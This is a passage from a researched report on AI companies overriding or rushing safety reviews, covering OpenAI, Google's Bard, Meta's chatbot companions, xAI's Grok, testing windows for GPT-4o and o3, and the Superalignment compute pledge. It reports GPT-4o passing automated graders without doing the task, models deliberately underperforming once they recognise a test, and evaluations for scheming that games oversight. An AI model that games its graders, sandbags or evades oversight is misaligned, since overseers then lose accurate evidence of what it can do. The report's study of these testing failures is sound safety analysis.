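Another director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the India test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The test became one of the concerns that led the directors to fire Altman briefly in November 2023, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. If Microsoft did keep the test from OpenAI's leadership, Altman may not have known about it at that meeting, which would weaken this complaint.

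Sworn evidence about the safety panel emerged in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the panel's review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). In a deposition, McCauley identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4.

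Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's former general counsel, and sent the model through the review anyway, according to AI Directory. But Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, claimed at the trial that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati's account is better evidence because she was describing her own actions under oath, while Molo was saying what he hoped to prove. By her account, an executive protected the review process, but nothing in the testimony indicates that the review changed the model or its launch.

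The witnesses had interests of their own. Murati now runs a competing AI company, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats after the attempt to remove Altman failed. Musk owns a rival developer, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how his lawyers used testimony from Murati, Toner and others to attack Altman's credibility. Murati's complaint was also broader than safety. She objected to Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

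OpenAI's lawyers rejected the lawsuit's allegations, and the jury sided with the company, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told Murati or the directors about safety reviews.

Even when the panel reviewed a model, the review may not have been demanding. Toner testified that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge.

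GPT-4's testers influenced the model through its training. OpenAI was still adjusting it, so a chemist who found a dangerous answer in the autumn could expect the company to train against it before the March launch. The testers had no comparable way to influence the decision to launch. OpenAI noted in the system card that taking part in the red team did not mean endorsing its deployment plans. The one formal body with a say over releases could not rely even on Microsoft, which had helped found it, to submit a test for review.

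## Have safety reviewers been overruled at Google, Meta and xAI?

GPT-4's testers gave their findings to OpenAI, which decided what to do with them. Some staff at Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok) went further and opposed a launch or asked for particular protections. All three companies released the products anyway, although Google and Meta seem to have accepted part of what their staff wanted. The evidence ranges from employees' emails to lawsuit allegations that no court has yet tested.

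### Google's Bard, 2023

In March 2023, two members of Google's Responsible Innovation group, which checked products against the company's AI principles, submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release of Bard. They thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements despite its safeguards. The group's director, Jen Gennai, then removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to two anonymous sources in The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

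Gennai disputes part of this. She told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She said reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. In a statement for Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), she said that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they had approved a "limited experimental launch".

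Neither statement denies that she removed the recommendation. On her account, the reviewers could only report, so a recommendation didn't belong in the document. But if the anonymous sources are right, the executives may have approved Bard without learning from the evaluation that two reviewers wanted to stop it.

Google says it released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates. Employees told Bloomberg that leaders had settled on the label "experiment" by December 2022, after declaring a "code red" over ChatGPT, because they thought the public might forgive an experiment's faults. By their account, that was about three months before the reviewers' evaluation, although the reviewers could still have strengthened the case for a limited launch.

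The evidence is firmer that the pressure came from above Gennai. The New York Times reviewed a recording in which she described a meeting between Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, and the research and safety executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council. By her account, Walker told them that releasing AI was the company's priority and said, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives answered that they would maintain safety standards.

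Ordinary employees objected too. Google had asked staff to try Bard before launch, and in screenshots that Bloomberg obtained, one called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third wrote that its scuba-diving answers could kill someone. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an employee's post pleading with Google not to launch Bard. These messages are better documented than the dispute over Gennai's edits, but the employees who wrote them had no formal role in the decision.

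The critics were right about Bard's accuracy. In *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test*, Associated Press reporter Liedtke (2023) found errors within a week of the release. Google warned on its help page that Bard might give inaccurate or offensive answers, according to Smithsonian Magazine. These accounts include no reports of injuries caused by Bard's advice. Some Google employees told Bloomberg that the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

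### Meta's AI companions, 2024 to 2026

Meta released AI companions, chatbots that play a character and can hold romantic conversations, in early 2024. The internal argument over them became public mainly through a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed against Meta in 2023 over child safety on Facebook and Instagram. In November 2025 he won access to chatbot records for that case. Meta had objected that producing them so close to the trial was "entirely infeasible", according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

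Torrez's office filed some of the resulting emails and messages in January 2026. They show that Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). The messages quoted in Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) are more mixed evidence, because staff were arguing about several things at once.

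One dispute was over whether adults should be allowed to create romantic characters under 18. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that he didn't think this was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it. They apparently got the policy they wanted. In a message that February, an employee whose name is redacted wrote that Zuckerberg thought adults should not be able to have romances with underage characters, and that younger teenagers, at least, should not get sexually explicit conversations.

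Staff had less success in securing protections for teenagers. According to notes from a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its approach in terms of choice and "non-censorship". In March, two employees discussed his refusal to create parental controls for the chatbots. One wrote that they had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of Meta's generative AI group had refused, citing "Mark's decision". Work on romance chatbots that under-18s could use also came up in the exchange. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, warned in an email that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions.

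Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of "cherry-picking documents". He said that even those documents showed Zuckerberg ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users and adults creating underage romantic characters. The February message supports him on both points, but it doesn't address the complaint about parental controls or rule out romance with minors that stops short of explicit sex. The parental controls complaint was the focus of Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing, so all the evidence of his views is second-hand.

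Even the restrictions he reportedly accepted failed. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters and offered sexual roleplay to users of all ages. That August, Reuters reported that Meta's guidelines called it "acceptable" for a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta said the guideline was an error and that it was changing its policies.

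One group of reviewers at Meta may have approved conduct that another group had warned about the year before. According to OECD's *Meta AI Chatbots Allowed Harmful Interactions with Children and Spread Misinformation* (2025), Meta's legal and ethics teams had approved the guidelines. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence on its own.

Meta removed teenagers' access to the companions in January 2026 until a new version is ready. By then it had faced two damaging press investigations and a backlash in Congress, and a trial was approaching, so the staff warnings of 2024 probably had little direct effect on the decision.

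At the trial, Meta's lawyer argued that the company had repeatedly told users that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law, and the total reached $942 million after a second phase before a judge, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). That briefing covers deceptive safety claims, recommendation algorithms, weak age checks and addictive design but doesn't mention chatbots, so the outcome doesn't settle who overruled whom on the companions.

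### xAI and Grok, 2025 and 2026

xAI had very few safety staff to overrule. For most of 2025, its AI safety team consisted of two or three people, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals, according to two anonymous sources who spoke to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation. A handful of senior leaders also oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

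xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and took more than a month to publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, according to The Verge. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that Google had also released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring without its safety report.

The most detailed account of an overruled objection at xAI comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who led work on its research tools and moved to the safety team full-time in July 2025. His allegations appear in the *Complaint* (2026) that the law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed for him in a California court. Kim says he asked for stronger tests of whether Grok could help make biological weapons, and for training that would make it refuse dangerous questions. He alleges that his manager, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, replied to such concerns that "AI safety is useless" and resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4.

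On 8 July, the day before Musk announced Grok 4, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed bad code. Kim blames clumsy instructions meant to counter a supposed political bias, which he says xAI should have fixed through training. Under either explanation, the immediate cause was not a lack of the biological-weapons safeguards he had asked for, so the episode is weak evidence of what his main proposals would have prevented.

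Kim then studied whether Grok discriminated between racial groups and sent a report to xAI's lawyers in August. He says he briefed Musk on 12 September and that Ba fired him three days later, shortly before a planned presentation to the company's leaders. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, allegedly argued against the firing during the meeting where Kim was fired. Kim says most of the safety team left afterwards.

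These are one side's claims, and Kim is seeking damages that include lost equity. But he gives dates and names several colleagues who could contradict him under oath. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026).

In Kim's account, Musk wanted proper safety testing and Ba ignored his orders. Other former employees blame Musk. According to The Decoder, one told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Futurism's *Safety Last* repeats another remark from the same Verge report, that safety was a "dead org" at xAI, so the Decoder and Futurism articles do not independently confirm each other. Both accounts of Musk could be partly true if he wanted xAI to obey the law and test for catastrophic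 risks but disliked limits on what Grok would say or draw.

Two of the Washington Post's sources said that safety teams at X, which had merged with xAI in March 2025, repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams also struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI. According to a summary of Gold, in *Source*, a single source told CNN that Musk had complained about the guardrails on Grok's image and video generator a few weeks before the scandal over its images.

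The Post also obtained a waiver in which xAI asked staff to accept work with sexual and disturbing material, and instructions for a Grok companion to be jealous and sexually forward. These documents show that xAI sought sexual content deliberately, but they contain no record of anyone rejecting the image warnings.

In December 2025, xAI added Grok's image editing to X, where anyone with an account could use it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Many of the images showed real women whom users had asked Grok to "undress". PBS reported that one of these women, the writer Ashley St. Clair, sued. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

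xAI added restrictions in stages. It first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, a step that experts and victims told Fortune (2026) was not a solution. Within a week Grok appeared to have new guardrails, according to CNN's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026). X's safety team then announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, in a statement read out on PBS. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images in the separate Grok app.

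Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that the company fixed any bug that hostile prompts exposed. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period in December. After the harm had occurred, xAI began recruiting more safety staff.

### How the cases compare

| Product | What staff wanted | Who decided otherwise | Reason given | What followed |
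|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | No release yet | Gennai, according to anonymous sources; senior leaders, according to her | It was a limited experiment | Factual errors, but no documented injury |
| Meta's companions | No underage romantic characters; parental controls | Zuckerberg, on parental controls, according to staff messages | Choice and "non-censorship", for looser rules generally | Sexual roleplay, including with underage characters |
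| Grok 4 | Stronger tests and refusals | Ba, according to Kim's lawsuit | "AI safety is useless" | No documented weapons harm; the cause of the antisemitic posts is in dispute |
| Grok's image editing on X | Action on the risk of illegal sexual images | Unnamed managers | None reported | Sexualised images on a huge scale |

The objecting staff had no veto in any of these accounts. At Google and xAI, the first person said to have overruled them was also in charge of safety work. Gennai ran the reviewers' group, and The Daily Beast's *Musk’s Hitler-Loving Chatbot Maker Hit by Exodus of Top Staff* describes Ba as xAI's research and safety lead when he left. These leaders could therefore weaken an objection before it reached top executives. At Meta, staff views did reach the chief executive, who seems to have accepted some and rejected others.

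Staff had more success when they asked for a specific limit than when they opposed a whole launch, and the most success when a firm rule already existed. Gennai told her group in December 2022 that a fairness score of 80 or 85% might be enough to release a product, but engineers still had to reach 100% in some areas, such as child safety. Google also required an ethics review for work on sensitive topics such as biometrics and children, but two employees told Bloomberg that reviews of most other products were nearly voluntary. Google had also based its refusals to release its earlier chatbot partly on written principles.

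Testing may have stopped one launch at Meta. Damon McCoy, an expert witness for New Mexico, cited internal tests in which the company's chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), published during the trial, probably describes the same tests. A working review process would have blocked a product that failed this badly, but Meta may have had other reasons for not releasing it.

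The possible success at xAI concerns a model called Grok Code 1. Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed it to avoid testing that European rules required, and that Musk, Ba's boss, "ultimately had to intervene". Kim doesn't say what Musk did, whether safety staff had alerted him, or whether the model was then tested.

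## How far did testing time shrink for GPT-4o and o3?

OpenAI spent about six months testing and retraining GPT-4. Newspapers reported that it later gave safety staff about a week to test GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and days to test o3, released in April 2025, before launch dates that executives had already set. A company can weaken its safety staff this way without overruling them.

These figures measure different things, so they don't show that testing time nearly vanished in about two years. The six months covered most of what OpenAI did to GPT-4 between pretraining and release, while the week covered one set of tests on a nearly finished model. How much the change matters depends on which parts of testing got shorter and whether those parts need weeks.

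### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o is a single model that accepts text, audio, images and video, and can answer in text, sound or images. Its release was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, which the company had published five months earlier. Evaluators had to rate the model's risk in four areas before the launch, because OpenAI had said it would not deploy a model that crossed the "high" threshold until safeguards lowered the rating to "medium".

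The fullest account of that work is a Washington Post report from July 2024, which the Sun Journal republished. Three people, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, said members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the new tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before testing began, the company invited employees to a party for the model at one of its San Francisco offices.

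The party proves fairly little, though later accounts repeat it more than any other detail. Companies book parties in advance, and the staff who complained expected GPT-4o to pass. Still, whoever sent the invitations evidently did not expect the tests to stop the launch.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed the one-week window, which makes it much better established than most claims from anonymous sources. He told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. OpenAI and the anonymous sources disagree about whether the short window made the tests worse.

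The representative also described preparations that make the week look less reckless. In April he realized that time would be short and spoke with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began rehearsing and booked human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model arrived. This cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

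Under this fallback plan, a bad test result would have led OpenAI to release a different version of GPT-4o, apparently on the same date. This gave testers influence over which version launched, which is more than GPT-4's testers are known to have had, but not over the schedule. OpenAI has not reported needing the plan.

The preparations were less help to the people who had to judge the results. The team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse them. Money can pay for evaluators to work in several cities at once, but it is less useful to a small group that has to read all the results, request any missing tests and debate what the results mean.

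### Whether staff tried to move the date

Employees complained about the compressed schedule, according to the Post report in the Sun Journal, but none of its sources described a formal request to postpone the launch. The preparedness representative said his team had the full support of top executives. By his account, he treated the date as fixed and negotiated over what would happen if the tests went badly.

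Two lawsuits make a stronger claim. One concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint* in that case alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Sam Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on 14 May. It also alleges that he "personally overruled" safety staff who demanded more time for red teaming. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes almost the same allegation.

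If that is true, staff tried to move the date and the chief executive stopped them. But these are allegations, not findings. The Raine plaintiffs attribute the one-week window to press reports and give no source for the claim that Altman overruled anyone. The second suit repeats the claim but adds no witness in that passage. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's event, which makes a competitive motive plausible but doesn't show that the launch was ever planned for a later date.

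The Raine plaintiffs also overstate the evidence about what followed. They write that the rushed launch triggered an "immediate exodus" of senior safety researchers, starting with Ilya Sutskever, who resigned the next day. But Sutskever had been absent since Altman returned as chief executive the previous November. They also quote William Saunders, a former research engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Saunders had resigned in February, three months before GPT-4o came out, so his complaint is evidence that OpenAI already had a habit of rushing safety work. The Wall Street Journal heard similar complaints from employees about rushed launches and inadequate testing, according to Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), though that summary doesn't link them to a particular model.

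### What the tests found

At launch, OpenAI said only that GPT-4o scored no higher than medium in any category. It published the ratings and the evidence for them in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, almost three months later.

| Risk | Rating before safeguards | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | With ten attempts at each hacking challenge, GPT-4o solved 19% at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level |
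| Biological threats | Low | It scored 69% on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting |
| Persuasion | Borderline medium | Its political articles and chatbots beat articles by professional writers in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not overall |
| Autonomy | Low | It failed all 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources |

These results support OpenAI's claim that a week was enough, at least for hacking and autonomy. The model failed nearly every hard challenge, which put it far below the level at which the framework would have blocked its release, and another month of the same tests would probably not have changed that. The persuasion rating was closer to a boundary, the one between low and medium. OpenAI could release the model with either rating, so only a much larger error would have changed the launch decision.

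OpenAI also tested GPT-4o for longer than newspaper headlines implied. It ran evaluations throughout development and then did what it called a "final sweep" before launch, which was most likely the disputed week. At least one study must have taken longer than a week, because OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people to measure how persuasive the voice version was and asked about their opinions again a week later. The voice version was less persuasive than human speakers, and almost none of its effect remained at the second survey.

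A fair comparison would therefore be between the final rounds of tests for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version of GPT-4 four days before release. By that measure, GPT-4o's week of testing was no shorter, although the two rounds covered different dangers and only GPT-4o's had to produce ratings under a written policy.

The loss of independent testing before release was clearer. The Alignment Research Center had tested versions of GPT-4 for autonomy before its release. For GPT-4o, OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Apollo Research, only after the text version was public. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation work, gave GPT-4o 86 long tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, and did not find a significant improvement on GPT-4. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive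 the people overseeing them, ran 14 tasks and concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, which in its usage means gaming human oversight to reach a goal. Both results were reassuring, but they came too late to affect the text launch.

### The voice feature had months

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice very differently from its text. More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions from early March to late June 2024. Ten people first tested a rough version that could hold only one exchange at a time. Thirty then tested a version with early safeguards, and 65 tested later candidates. In the last phase, 65 people used the voice feature in the iPhone app as customers would.

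During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI responded by training the model on approved voices and adding a classifier that cuts off the audio if the voice changes. In the company's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, but it also ended some harmless conversations, particularly in languages other than English.

OpenAI also compared an early version with the released one on the same tests:

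| Behaviour | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a person by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Complies when identification is harmless, as with a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |
| Handles questions about a speaker's traits correctly | 60% | 84% |

The last row covers questions the model should refuse, such as how intelligent a speaker sounds, and questions it should answer cautiously, such as what accent the speaker has. These gains came from retraining between the two versions, so they are fairly direct evidence of what safety work did.

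By OpenAI's own account, safety work delayed the public release of the voice feature. Held told the Post that OpenAI initially withheld some multimedia features "to continue our safety work". By July the company expected continuing safety tests to delay the voice mode until the autumn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

The Decoder read the delay as another sign of haste, since OpenAI had led many users to expect the voice mode straight away. That is a fair reading, because a company that shows off a feature before testing it properly will sometimes have to postpone it, and the delay may only restore the time that careful testing needed from the start. It is also unclear whether safety staff pressed for the delay or whether everyone involved could tell that the feature was not ready. Still, OpenAI made customers wait for the voice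 mode while it was tested, which it had not done with the text version.

### Days for o3

The preparedness representative recalled that after GPT-4o, the team said "Let's not do it again." Held said OpenAI had committed to allocating more time in future.

On 11 April 2025, nine months after those statements appeared, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate OpenAI's models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the work, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. They said tests had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing the risks that testers found. OpenAI was then preparing to release o3, one of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

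Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. An account from eight people is harder to dismiss than the one from three people about GPT-4o. But it is unclear from the summaries which teams the eight belonged to, or whether "days" described all of the testing for o3 or only each group's time with a late version.

Some outside researchers may have had considerably longer to test o3. OpenAI previewed the model on 20 December 2024, nearly four months before its release, and at first offered it only to safety researchers who applied for access (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*). If they received it promptly, testing of o3 lasted months in total, much as it had for GPT-4. But they would have been testing an early version, which OpenAI could keep changing until April.

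A former technical employee also objected, in the Financial Times report, to OpenAI testing "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model still in development, and then releasing a different version. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder.

An evaluator will probably learn more from three weeks with an almost finished checkpoint than from three days with the final model, provided that little changes afterwards. But the last stretch of post-training can alter what a model refuses and how well it uses tools, and outsiders cannot see how much of it remained when the tests were run. OpenAI could address this by rerunning a sample of the tests on the released model and publishing both sets of scores. The practice of testing unfinished versions began before o3, since the Alignment Research Center never had the final version of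 GPT-4.

OpenAI also faced a complaint that it may not have run some tests at all. The company had committed to checking whether someone could customise a model for a purpose such as making biological weapons. This check involves building a special dataset, training the model on it and having experts judge the result. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, the company reported that a customised GPT-4o could solve one biological task but gave no such result for newer models.

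Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the shorter schedule. He said automation had made the company's tests more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that no standard rule required tests on customised models and that it described its methods openly.

Automation is a reasonable answer to the complaint that testing took only days, but not to the complaint about missing tests, because faster testing doesn't explain why nobody fine-tuned the newer models to test them. OpenAI revised its safety framework the same month. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, though he was otherwise glad to see the update.

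No published account describes an o3 tester asking OpenAI to postpone the release. Some of the eight people who spoke to a newspaper just before the launch may have hoped that publicity would delay it, but OpenAI released o3 within a week of the article.

### What automation can speed up

Simple probability shows where Heidecke's defence is strong. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 runs of a test. Each run has a 0.999 chance of looking fine, so if the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all look fine is 0.999 to the power *n*. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is:

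1 − 0.999ⁿ

Testers would have about a 50% chance of detecting the fault with 700 runs and about a 95% chance with 3,000. A fault ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many runs for the same chance.

Computers make it easy to do many test runs. If each run takes ten minutes, 3,000 runs take one machine about three weeks but a hundred machines only five hours. A team that has automated its tests can honestly say that it did in an afternoon what used to take most of a month.

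The same arithmetic shows that a small batch of failed trials is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. GPT-4o failed all 100 trials of the self-copying tasks. If those trials were independent attempts at similar tasks, a model that succeeded 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 100. GPT-4o also failed all 10 trials of some machine-learning tasks from METR, and a model that succeeded 26% of the time would have about the same chance of failing all 10. More trials would have narrowed the range of plausible success rates in both cases. Automation helps safety staff run more trials, as well as helping the schedule.

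Testers still need to grade the runs correctly. In a few of the autonomy trials, GPT-4o passed the automated grader without doing the task, which OpenAI discovered only by reading the transcripts. In one, the model had started a web server that looked right from the outside but ignored the instruction to get its answers from a language model. These grading errors overstated what GPT-4o could do. If a grader instead missed half of all real faults, a fault that occurred in 1 in 1,000 runs would be detected in only 1 in 2,000, and testers would need about 6,000 runs for a 95% chance of noticing it.

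A more serious problem arises when the test cannot trigger the fault, because no number of runs will reveal it then. The Raine plaintiffs' *First Amended Complaint* describes a likely example, using figures that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time when testers made a single request, but its score fell to 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges.

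At that rate, the model failed in roughly one conversation out of four, so ten suitable conversations would have had about a 95% chance of exposing the problem. Single questions might never have exposed it, even if testers had asked a million of them. Too few people had both thought to test long conversations for this danger and had time to write them.

That inference needs some caution, because the longer conversations may also have been harder in other ways, and the GPT-4o of 2025 was not necessarily the model that OpenAI released in May 2024. Most of OpenAI's red teamers held conversations of several turns with GPT-4o, so the figures don't support the plaintiffs' argument that OpenAI tested it almost entirely with isolated questions. But those red teamers concentrated on voice, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

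People also have to notice dangers that nobody has listed yet. GPT-4o's red teamers produced material that OpenAI then turned into automated tests, so those tests came after a person had noticed something odd. Testers reportedly found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into testing. A second round of testing usually depends on what the first round found, so hiring more testers can shorten the process only to a limited extent.

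Some harms take time to assess even after someone has spotted them. During early tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI saw people use language that suggested an emotional bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company judged these cases benign but said it needed to study how such effects developed over longer periods. That would have taken a study lasting months, or a release to a small group whom researchers could follow, so delaying the launch by a few days or weeks would not have been enough.

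### Whether the windows kept shrinking

The available figures run from GPT-4 to the GPT-6 models, with large gaps. "Official" means OpenAI published the information, and "reported" means it comes from the press.

| Model | Released | Time for testing before release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months, including retraining; final adversarial tests four days before launch | Official |
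| GPT-4o, text | May 2024 | One week for the final catastrophic-risk tests; no METR or Apollo tests until after launch | Week reported, and an OpenAI representative agreed; timing of outside tests official |
| GPT-4o, voice | Later in 2024 | Nearly four months of outside red teaming | Official |
| o1 | September 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
| o3 | April 2025 | Days for some staff and outside groups; preview for selected researchers from December | Days reported; preview official |
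| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Several weeks of outside review of OpenAI's test methods | Official |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Outside groups tested early versions; length unknown | Access official |
| GPT-6 models | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

The reported testing windows shrank between 2023 and 2025, but this table doesn't establish a steady trend. GPT-4's six months and o3's days may describe different stages of the same kind of process. The best-supported decline is in how long evaluators had with late versions of o3, because people who took part complained about it. There are no figures after o3, so a claim that testing kept getting shorter through GPT-5 and GPT-6 would be a guess.

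More is known about what outside testers of GPT-5 could do than about how long they had. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that, before launch, it had arranged outside tests of the model's autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Groups working on hacking and biology received versions with and without safeguards. Some others could read the model's "chain of thought", the working it writes out before answering, which can show that a model is deliberately underperforming because it has recognised a test. OpenAI paid the groups that accepted payment and said that no payment depended on the results.

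This access was far deeper than before GPT-4o's text launch, when METR and Apollo had none. Deeper access can make up for some lost time, because an evaluator who can read a model's reasoning may find in a day what would take weeks to infer from its answers.

In late 2026 the companies went further by letting some outsiders work inside them. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo and two other research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential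 information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded assessors could help with the part of the problem that automation doesn't address. An assessor who has spent months inside a company already knows its tools and earlier models, and can start thinking about a new model's likely faults while it is still in training. One week of testing would then follow a much longer period of preparation, much as OpenAI's preparedness team tried to arrange for itself in April 2024.

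The companies' announced terms mainly cover access and publication. They don't let an assessor postpone a release, so one who needed three more weeks would still have to persuade the executives who set the date. OpenAI also has the right to ask for a delay in publication, so the public might learn of an assessor's doubts only after the model is in use.

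## What became of OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to that problem. Its alignment researchers ran short of computer chips, and the company dissolved the team ten months after announcing it.

The team had no part in approving releases, so keeping the pledge in full would not have directly changed a launch. But research and products used the same chips, and the same executives allocated them. The team was also in about as strong a position as safety staff could hope for, since a co-founder helped lead it and OpenAI had publicly promised it a specific share of computing power. The amount it received is therefore a fair test of how safety work fared at OpenAI when it competed with products.

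The research could also have affected later launches. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment and one of the team's two leaders, described the situation that worried him most, in which a company has a model that is "probably fine" but some experts still have doubts, and each week of delay costs the company a fortune. The experts ask for another week, their tests are inconclusive, and they ask again. Leike thought the way to avoid this was to get much better at measuring how aligned a model is, which was part of his team's job.

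### The team and its plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the main technical problems by mid-2027. At the time, developers trained chatbots largely by having people rate the chatbots' answers. That works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and OpenAI's superalignment team expected people to lose that ability as models improved.

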